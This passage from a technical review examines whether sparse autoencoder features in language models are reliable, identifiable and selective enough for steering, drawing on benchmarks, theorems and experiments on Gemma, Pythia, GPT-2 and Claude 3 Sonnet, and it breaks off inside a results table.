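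In *SAEBench*, a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features detect concepts significantly better than individual coordinates of the residual stream. The differences between SAE designs were small and noisy. In the first-letter experiments, however, no SAE's features matched an ordinary probe that uses the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with probes on a wide range of classification tasks. According to Chanin and colleagues, SAEs did worse than simple linear probes on data both like and unlike the training examples, even when the probes had very few examples to learn from.

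A probe has an advantage over a feature because it is trained to detect the labelled concept. A monosemantic feature could still detect that concept less accurately because it represents something slightly narrower or broader than the label. But premise 2 requires a feature for the concept a user wants to control, and a feature for a neighbouring concept is not a full substitute.

### Matryoshka SAEs and what they improve

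Absorption is a result of the training loss, so a different loss might prevent it. The best-supported remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, in which nested portions of the feature list must each reconstruct the activation. In its simplest form, the loss is

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum covers several values of m. Suppose that the "starts with S" feature is in the first portion and the "short" feature is not. If the general feature is silent on "short", the first portion can't reconstruct the letter, and the error there goes up. Absorption no longer comes free.

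In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs were the best of seven designs on five of eight measures, at L0 values from about 40 to 200. The five included absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change the continent a model assigns to Paris without changing the language. Karvonen and colleagues reported an advantage of 30 to 40% over other designs on absorption and one other measure. That other measure is how much ablating the gender features improves a probe that has learned to predict people's professions partly from their gender.

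The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs grew with width. Between 4,000 and 65,000 features, absorption got worse in all the other designs but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs also generally got better at removing the unwanted gender signal, while most others got worse. This is some evidence that larger SAEs don't have to isolate concepts less well.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than the best alternatives, and above an L0 of 200 they often had no advantage. Their lead on the gender test also disappeared in Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to how weakly the small model represents the concepts. More importantly for premise 2, the main results of that test come from ablating 20 features at once, and RAVEL uses a learned mask that can select many features. A high score shows that a modest group of features isolates a concept, which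 is useful, but it doesn't show that one feature does.

Matryoshka SAEs also bring back hedging, because their first portions act as very narrow SAEs. Absorption subtracts part of the specific concept from the general feature's encoder and hedging adds part of it, so in principle the two can cancel. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving each portion's loss its own weight. In a simulation with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 on the inner portion gave almost perfect features. In Gemma-2-2B, making each portion count about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. However, larger weights did better on the gender test, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. They also show that a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every concept,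 and suggest learning a separate one for each feature.

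## Whether the features are the model's own variables

According to premise 3, features are quantities the model's later layers compute with. SAE training doesn't test this, because it uses only one layer's activations. The premise could still be true if those activations revealed which directions the model uses and training found those directions.

### An impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data alone can't reveal the factors behind it. Suppose that the data depends on two or more factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), which are statistically independent and have a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z). The proof constructs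 f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables look the same from every angle, so this doesn't change their distribution.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1 for each coordinate separately.

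For any process that generates data from z, a second process could start from f(z), undo f and continue in the same way. Both would produce the same data, so a method that uses only the data must return the same representation for both. That representation can't be disentangled with respect to both sets of factors.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the data and the method, which researchers should state openly, but not that it is impossible in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets and found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

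### What sparsity adds

SAEs assume that an activation is a sum of concept directions and that only a few concepts are present at once. Neither assumption is part of the theorem, and in simple cases the two are enough to identify the true directions. If two concepts have perpendicular directions and rarely occur together, a plot of the activations has two arms, one along each true direction, and rotating the plot gives visibly different data. The L1 penalty is also lower when the SAE's features match the true directions. For an activation of length 1 along a true direction, the penalty is 1 if the SAE has a feature in that direction, but 1.41 if it has to combine two features at 45 degrees on either side.

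The sparsest description isn't always the true one. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions sometimes occur together by chance, each at strength 1. With one feature per concept, the sparsity penalty for the combination is 2. An SAE with a spare feature can represent the combination with that feature alone, pointed halfway between the two directions, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours three features even though there are only two concepts, and feature absorption has a similar cause.

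*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a simplified SAE is certain to recover the true concept directions. This SAE has no sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to detect a feature and to write it. The paper assumes that no two concept directions form an acute angle. If concepts are so rare that almost no activation contains two of them, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. These directions are the only solution if the SAE also has exactly as many features as there are concepts.

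When concepts occur together, an SAE with the true directions can still get the concepts' strengths wrong, as in the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees. The errors can change which concept looks strongest. In one of the paper's examples, two concepts have opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, while a third has its own axis and a strength of 0.5. The SAE gives them values of 0.2, 0 and 0.5. These errors matter less for steering by addition, which uses only the direction.

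The condition on the number of features is more serious for steering. In the 120-degree example, an SAE with four features could have them point in opposite directions along two perpendicular axes. Without a sparsity penalty, it would reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly, yet only one of its features would match a concept. An L1 penalty would discourage this solution, but nobody knows the right number of features for a language model.

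*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training algorithm that adjusts the encoder's constants can recover all the true features if the data follows a particular statistical model. However, it is hard to check whether real activations fit this statistical model when the true features are unknown.

Researchers could also use information that the impossibility theorem leaves out, such as how the model's later layers respond to the activations. Two sets of factors may explain the activations equally well, while the later layers respond to only one of them. Standard SAEs, which are trained on reconstruction error, don't use this information. Cui and colleagues mention a proposal by Braun and colleagues to train SAEs on how the reconstruction affects the model's output instead.

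### A guarantee from pairs of texts

Joshi and colleagues obtain a guarantee by changing the training data. Their sparse shift autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the activations of two texts. For example, one text might describe a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and the other an ugly, grey, round, metallic frame. Each text involves five concepts, but only three of them change. If activations are linear in the concepts, so that x = Ac, everything that stays the same cancels out:

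x′ − x = A(c′ − c)

The autoencoder therefore has to find only the directions of concepts that vary within pairs. The guarantee requires these directions to be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions, though the model may represent many more concepts. It also requires that, for any two varying concepts, some pairs change one without the other. Under these and some technical conditions, the autoencoder recovers the directions up to order and scale if it reconstructs the differences as well as possible and, on average, uses no more changes per pair than actually occur. Any mixture of the true directions could reconstruct the differences equally well, but would need more changes on average.

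In a small test with correlated concepts, the shift autoencoder had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a published Gemma Scope SAE and 0.77 for a linear probe. Its advantage over the SAE was much smaller on more realistic data. For refusal, the shift autoencoder scored 0.62, the Gemma Scope SAE 0.61 and the probe 0.90. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, because they used an L1 constraint instead of a count of changes and gave the autoencoder as many features as the activation has dimensions, since the true number of varying concepts was unknown.

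### Tests with known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well ordinary SAEs recover the true directions in artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct settings, 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, which nobody knows for a real model.

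In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK recovered only 7 to 9%. BatchTopK differs from TopK in keeping the largest values across a batch of tokens instead of on each token. In every design, almost all the recovered directions were the most common ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none, though those three still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

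The artificial space is very crowded, which may make the task harder than it is in a real model. The dot product of two random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. If 20 concepts are present at strength 1, they add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to the measurement of any other concept. For 160 concepts in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives about 0.26. But TopK succeeded on the easier version, so that version was solvable, and the test also leaves out the correlations between real concepts. TopK again did best on another artificial benchmark, which does include correlations. The average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest feature was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on L0, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs.

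### Partly random SAEs

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random kinds. In a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE is trained. In a frozen encoder, the detection weights stay random. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They argue that if the usual measures reward finding the right features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than all three.

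They ran the main comparison on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score is RAVEL's Disentangle score. On automated interpretability, the best partly random SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. The researchers conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

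The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. It relies on the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does equally well on all of them. Across several layers and models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the most striking result, is also far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction r is almost perpendicular to any given concept direction t. Turning it 37 degrees towards t gives

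d = 0.8r + 0.6t

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Groups of features can do better still, because their random parts partly cancel. If ten features start from unrelated directions and all turn towards the same concept, their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with it. RAVEL can edit many features at once, so a soft-frozen SAE could do well by learning the concept across a group.

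Training the decoder directions improves causal editing. In single runs with an L0 of 160 or more, an SAE with a strictly frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained SAE. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, so fixed random directions achieve at most about half of the trained SAE's improvement over that baseline.

But the freedom to turn can't fully explain the scores. When the researchers required a cosine similarity of 0.95, each direction could turn by only about 18 degrees and reach a cosine similarity of 0.31 with a concept, yet causal editing still scored 0.68. Groups of features may again explain the result, since ten such features could together reach about 0.72 with a concept, but each separate direction would be mostly random. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that any one feature has the right direction, which steering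 with a single feature requires.

The comparisons at other sites are less informative. At a deeper layer of Gemma-2-2B and in the middle of Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, so a partly random SAE had almost no success to match.

### Language models with random weights

Another control randomises the language model's weights and leaves the SAE unchanged. A model with random weights can't have learned any concepts, so if its features look as interpretable as a trained model's, interpretability is poor evidence about what a trained model computes.

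In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE, then used the explanations to judge whether markings on other texts correctly showed where each feature was active. In many settings, these judgments scored similarly for trained and random models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

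Heap and colleagues explain that activations can inherit their structure from text. Each token is rare, and even a random model gives it a consistent vector. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of new directions with the same sparse coefficients z. An SAE could therefore find a feature for a token even if the model does nothing useful with that feature. In artificial examples, random networks with a ReLU also seemed to preserve this structure, and perhaps to strengthen it.

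Heap and colleagues' results appear to conflict with the control in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which they cite as showing that automated scores separate trained from random one-layer models. They also found lower scores for small random models than for small trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models. The earlier result was mixed, since the median score was higher for the model with shuffled weights than for the trained one.

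Differences in model size and scoring method may account for some of this, but in both studies many features of random models respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while in random models it tended to stay low. Trained models do have richer features, but an average interpretability score doesn't measure that richness or whether later layers use a feature.

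### Different seeds, sizes and amounts of data

If features were the model's own variables, training an SAE repeatedly should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features when their random seeds differ. In the same year, Leask and colleagues argued that features aren't canonical units, meaning a basic set that stays the same however the SAE is trained. They showed that features change with the SAE's size and that researchers can merge features from different SAEs.

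Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features change from one seed to another. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 using different seeds. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one of that SAE's decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

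The stable features, which reappeared at least 95% of the time, mattered more to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than the unstable features, which reappeared at most 5% of the time. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, and this still did less damage. The explanations of unstable features also tended to describe the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

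Unstable features, however, lie in a part of the activation space that is similar from one SAE to the next, although each SAE divides it differently, so they aren't simply noise. For example, two SAEs might learn the plane that contains the circle of weekdays but learn different directions within it, and neither need be wrong. This suggests that, for steering, a group of features may be more meaningful than any one of them.

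The evidence for a shared region needs careful interpretation because the region is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, unstable features span about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so some overlap would occur by chance. Better evidence is that a classifier the researchers trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on other SAEs.

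The stable features are evidence against reading the soft-frozen result to mean that ordinary training barely improves on random directions. Korznikov and colleagues had suggested something close to this after noticing that decoder directions stayed near their starting points early in training, even though the loss had nearly levelled off. But if two features started from unrelated random directions and each turned 37 degrees towards the same concept, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 needed for a match. The stable features in GPT-2 must have turned much more than 37 degrees. Reproducibility can therefore distinguish trained SAEs from soft-frozen ones where causal editing fails to. It doesn't prove premise 3, because features for common tokens in a random model might be just as reproducible.

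Reproducibility also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. They matched features one to one, separately for encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

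| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At the smallest training budget, reconstruction was nearly as good as that of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and several other standard scores changed little or rose and fell without a clear pattern. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a larger training run would find the same features. In one pair of loosely matched features, the one from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while the one from the larger run responded to mathematical expressions and code.

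More data may not be enough to make SAEs agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually agree with one trained on all of it, but the proof assumes that the best solution is unique apart from the order of its features. If several sets of features give the same lowest loss, more data can't determine which set an SAE learns. The comparison with a single large run also doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the amount of data, since two runs on 500 million tokens might also differ somewhat.

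### Whether steering needs the model's own variables

Steering doesn't strictly require premise 3, so none of this rules it out. Researchers can store a direction that works and keep using it, even if another seed would not have produced the same feature. If they retrain the SAE, they may have to find and test a new direction.

When Joshi and colleagues gave their shift autoencoder more features than there were varying concepts, its MCC, which measures recovery of the true concepts, fell substantially, but its steering accuracy rose. They measured steering accuracy by how closely a steering vector matched the direction of the actual change in activation between two texts. A larger set of features may be more likely to include one good direction, even if the set as a whole matches the concepts less well.

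Recovering the true variables may matter more when conditions change. In another test, the researchers used words for occupations to learn a direction that switches English to French, then applied it to words for household objects. The shift autoencoder's direction transferred well, while directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. This supports the idea that identifiable directions generalise better, although the test covered only one concept and compared activations rather than generated text.

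An inexact direction also makes steering less efficient. If a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the ideal direction, moving the activation 10 units along the ideal direction requires an edit of 10 / 0.6 ≈ 16.7 units along the feature. This edit also moves the activation about 13.3 units in a perpendicular direction. The target behaviour may change as intended, but the perpendicular part may change other behaviour.

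## Whether steering a feature changes only its own concept

According to premise 4, changing a feature changes only that feature's concept in the model's behaviour. Several groups have tested this by editing features and measuring the effects on both the target concept and others.

### How one edit reaches other features

In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, adding 2 units of the second direction cut the first feature's value from 2 to 1, although the SAE recovers single concepts perfectly. In general, adding δ units of dⱼ changes the activation's dot product with dᵢ by

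δ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

which here is 2 × (−½) = −1. The dot product with the third direction also falls by 1, but the ReLU hides this because the third feature was already at zero.

The interference grows in proportion to the edit, so steering at ten times a feature's maximum activation causes ten times as much as the feature ever causes in ordinary text. Directions in a real SAE usually overlap much less than these three, but there are thousands of them, and later layers may be unaffected by some of the interference or may amplify it.

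### Moving Paris to Asia

The RAVEL benchmark, described earlier, tests whether changing one fact about an entity also changes others. For example, researchers replace a continent feature's value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. The Disentangle score averages the Cause score, for answers that should change, and the Iso score, for answers that should stay the same.

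Huang and colleagues built the benchmark from cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They kept mainly prompts that the model already answered correctly, and tested each method on entities or prompt wordings it had not seen in training. One of the methods was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a group of directions by training directly on the results of such replacements. A multi-task version also trains on the answers that should stay the same. These are some of the Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, in percent:

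| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe trained on attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit with no effect would score 50, so the SAE did slightly worse than leaving the model alone. But it was not a strong SAE, since Huang and colleagues trained it on only 100,000 sentences per entity type. They also passed its reconstruction to the model without adding back the reconstruction error, so some wrong answers may come from information the reconstruction lost.

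Some of the difficulty comes from the language model. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. A low Iso score may therefore mean that the model ties two attributes together, in which case a better SAE would not help much.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, asked whether SAE features separate attributes better than the model's own coordinates, which they call neurons. They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew, and four publicly available SAEs. For each set of features, they trained a mask that chose which values to copy from one city to another so as to change the country but not the continent, or the reverse. The scores for changing the country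 were:

| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's ReLU SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo's SAE, trained on the model's output | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo's SAE, trained on output and later layers | 59 | 44 |

Scores for changing the continent were within five points of these. Only OpenAI's SAE kept up with the neurons, and none came near DAS.

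Even the neurons' score of about 70 is less impressive than it looks. The mask over the neurons copied 89% of the coordinates when the country had to change and 12% when the country had to stay the same. The country was right at least 96% of the time, but the continent was right only about half the time. Many pairs of cities share a continent, so copying nearly all or nearly none of the coordinates often gives the right continent by luck.

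Poor reconstruction explains part of the SAEs' failure. With one Apollo SAE at layer 1, the model lost almost all its knowledge of the cities before anyone edited a feature. In the country test at layer 5, however, the model still got more than 80% of the facts right with either Apollo SAE's reconstruction, but both SAEs scored only 44.

The test is also stricter than premise 4 requires. To pass, the model must place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, even though changing the country should also change the continent. DAS shows that GPT-2's activations allow country and continent to be separated, at least for replacements among the 40 cities DAS was trained on. An SAE whose features covered the same directions could in principle do equally well.

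In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues ran RAVEL on newer SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and trained the mask to change the target while preserving the other attributes. A supervised method that combined DAS with such a mask scored 0.87. All the newer designs beat plain ReLU, and Matryoshka SAEs did best among them. Scores were unexpectedly better at L0 values above 400 than in the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tight limit on active features, which is supposed to separate concepts, can also force several of them into one feature.

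These scores provide little evidence about steering with one feature, because the mask can copy many features at once, and partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on the same test. SAEBench's targeted probe perturbation tests ablation. Researchers ablate the features most relevant to one class of text, such as biographies of dentists, and compare how much accuracy that class's probe loses with how much the probes for other classes lose. Matryoshka SAEs did best here too. But SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B scored higher than SAEs trained on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because probes on the random model were already less accurate before ablation.

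### Four concepts at once

Mueller and colleagues came closer to ordinary steering, in which a researcher finds the single best feature for a concept and turns it up. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four labelled concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The grammar produced about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" has the values passive, past, neutral and news. Mueller and colleagues could also make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often in the training data to test whether the SAEs would fail to separate them.

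They trained several kinds of SAE on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. On the final layer, they trained the sparse shift autoencoder described earlier, which learns from differences between pairs of texts. On the DCI-ES measures, all the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features carried information about one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes limited to a small number of features generally needed about ten before their accuracy levelled off, though with the ReLU SAEs accuracy was still rising at ten.

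From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering a feature would change only its own concept. They expected any failure to occur because one feature out of ten was too weak to change its concept, not because it also changed other concepts.

To test this, they took the feature whose activation correlated best with each concept value and clamped it to five times its maximum, adding back the reconstruction error. A probe on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. If Δᵢⱼ is the change in value j when they steer with the feature for value i, the selectivity of that feature is

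Sᵢ = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

The sum leaves out all values of the target's own concept, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Mueller and colleagues also define a converse score, independence, which compares how much a concept value's own feature changes it with how much the features for other concepts do.

With a correlation of only 0.1 between science and positive sentiment in the training data, the selectivity scores were:

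| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, mean | Pythia-70M, best feature | Gemma-2-2B, mean | Gemma-2-2B, best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

Steering raised the target concepts, so the features were not too weak. But a selectivity of 0.25 means that the changes in other concepts add up to four times the change in the target. There are seven to nine other concepts, depending on the target, so each changes about half as much as the target on average. At a selectivity of 0.45, the total is 2.2 times the target change, and the average is a little over a quarter of the target change. A feature that changed every concept equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. Steering a feature therefore changes its own concept more than it changes the others on average, but not by nearly enough to support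 premise 4.

The score is somewhat too strict because voice and tense have two values each, so a shift from present to past counts once for the rise in "past" and again for the equal fall in "present". Counting each concept once would improve the numbers, but it would not show that steering a feature changes only its own concept, since even the best feature in the table has side effects as large in total as its intended effect.

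The ReLU results are also weaker evidence than the TopK results. On Gemma, about half of the ReLU SAE's features were active at a time, so it was hardly sparse. The TopK SAE kept more than 99% of its features inactive but explained only 78% of the variance. The features of the sparse shift autoencoder, the only design theoretically guaranteed to find the true concepts under suitable conditions, were not reliably selective either.

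This may be because Mueller and colleagues picked features by what the features detect rather than by their effects. When they instead chose features by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe, steering had much larger effects and was slightly less selective.

Alternatively, the features may have been less disentangled than their scores suggested. The tests with artificial encoders showed that a wide representation can get a high disentanglement score even if it mixes concepts, and these SAEs had thousands of features for 11 concept values. Either way, the score did not predict the effects of steering.

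These generated sentences are much narrower than the usual training text for SAEs, and the selectivity scores come from a probe rather than from the model's output. Mueller and colleagues present the study as a way to understand why steering fails, and leave measuring how often it fails to larger benchmarks. The selectivity table also omits difference-in-means and probe directions, so it can't show whether SAE features are more or less selective than those alternatives.

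### Why additive effects can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also checked whether features interfere with one another's effects. They call two features disjoint if steering with both changes a concept by the sum of the changes that each causes alone. They steered with pairs of features at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, and compared the actual change with that sum. The prediction was almost perfect, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder and both models.

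It would be easy to take this as proof that the features control separate things. An invented example shows why it isn't:

| Steering with | Change in "past" | Change in "science" |
|---|---|---|
| The tense feature | +4 | +2 |
| The science feature | +3 | +5 |
| Both | +7 | +7 |

The two features' effects add exactly, yet each feature changes both concepts. If the later layers acted as a single linear map, the effects of any two directions would add, even if the directions were nearly identical. Additivity shows that neither feature alters the other's effect, but selectivity depends on which concepts each feature changes.

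Additivity is still useful because it makes side effects predictable and may let a researcher cancel them. In the example, steering with the tense feature at full strength and the science feature at −0.4 changes "past" by 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 and "science" by 2 − 2 = 0. This method requires combining features and measuring each side effect in advance. It also assumes that effects still add at negative strengths, but the experiment used only positive ones.

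### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Following Anthropic's earlier demonstrations of steering, its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested for side effects in a large model. Durmus and colleagues chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered with each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and ran every evaluation on every feature. The evaluations covered general and medical knowledge, nine kinds of social bias, and opinions on abortion and immigration.

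At strengths between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on the model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, and results on medical questions were similar. The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The bridge demonstration described earlier used a strength of 10, so it probably weakened the model's general abilities.

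Within the usable range, many features had the expected effects. Raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47.

But some of the side effects were as large as the intended ones. A feature active on discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active in text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, compared with a change of only 3.9 points from a feature specifically about immigration.

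A natural explanation for the immigration result is that people who oppose abortion are more likely than others to oppose immigration, so their writing may have taught the model to treat the two views as parts of one outlook. Anthropic likewise suggests that the features represent correlated concepts. The model itself may therefore link the two concepts, as it may link a city's country and language in RAVEL. The change is still a side effect, because neither view follows from the other.

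Deciding what counts as a side effect can be difficult in such tests. Steering a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. This could be a shift to the right or the intended neutrality, since an even split between the two sides would also give 50%.

The most encouraging results came from broad features. Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 5 on a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy on the bias questions held steady. A neutrality feature reduced all nine kinds of bias, possibly with a slight loss of accuracy. A broad effect helps someone who wants less bias of every kind, so steering can be useful here without being selective in the sense of premise 4.

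The study also shows that a test of general ability can't replace a test of selectivity. The unwanted changes in age bias and immigration answers happened at steering strengths that hardly affected scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge of subjects such as history and medicine.

Durmus and colleagues describe the results as mixed and preliminary. They tested 29 features out of millions, relied on multiple-choice questions, and estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also steered on every token, including the user's question, so some effects may come from changes in how the model processed the question. In a few preliminary trials, prompting had side effects comparable to those of feature steering. They conclude that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

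### Making the directions nearly orthogonal

If overlapping directions cause interference, training an SAE to keep its directions apart might reduce it. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, develop this reply to the problem. They add a penalty to the SAE's reconstruction loss:

λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The sum covers pairs of different features, so the penalty is zero only if all decoder directions are perpendicular.

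They justify it with a theorem about a simplified model, in which the output depends on the activation's dot products with the decoder directions. They compare the output after an edit of size δ with the output that the same edit would produce without interference. On average over features, the squared difference is at most a constant times

B + δ²(m − 1)μ

where m is the number of features, μ is the average squared dot product between different directions, and B is the interference already present before the edit. In the example of three directions, μ is ¼ and δ is 2, so the second term is 4 × 2 × ¼ = 2. This equals the sum of the squared changes in the two features that nobody meant to edit, each of which fell by 1.

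The penalty can't remove the overlap completely. The SAE in the main experiment has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, so by the Welch bound, the typical dot product between two of its directions must be at least about 0.02. Random directions in that space already have a typical dot product of about 0.02. So the penalty can at best reduce the average overlap of trained directions to the level of random ones, and a low average overlap doesn't by itself show that the features match concepts.

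Miller and colleagues applied the penalty to a TopK SAE in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using a dataset of worked mathematics problems. They then froze the SAE's decoder and fine-tuned the language model with the SAE in place. Unlike ordinary SAE steering, this changes the model to suit the features. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between the strictest penalty and no penalty.

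The steering test used 12 features for men's names and 30 problems about a man. Each swap switched off the feature for the original name wherever it was active and added the direction for another name. When the feature for "Mike" was replaced with one for the prefix "aqua", the model solved the problem correctly with Aquaman as the main character. Across 3,960 swaps between names, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. The model solved the problems about equally well in both conditions.

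This is a clear improvement in how often the edit works, but premise 4 concerns what else changes, and there the results are less consistent. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original wording survived the edit (higher is better) and how much the set of active features changed (lower is better):

| Penalty λ | Original wording kept | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
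| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

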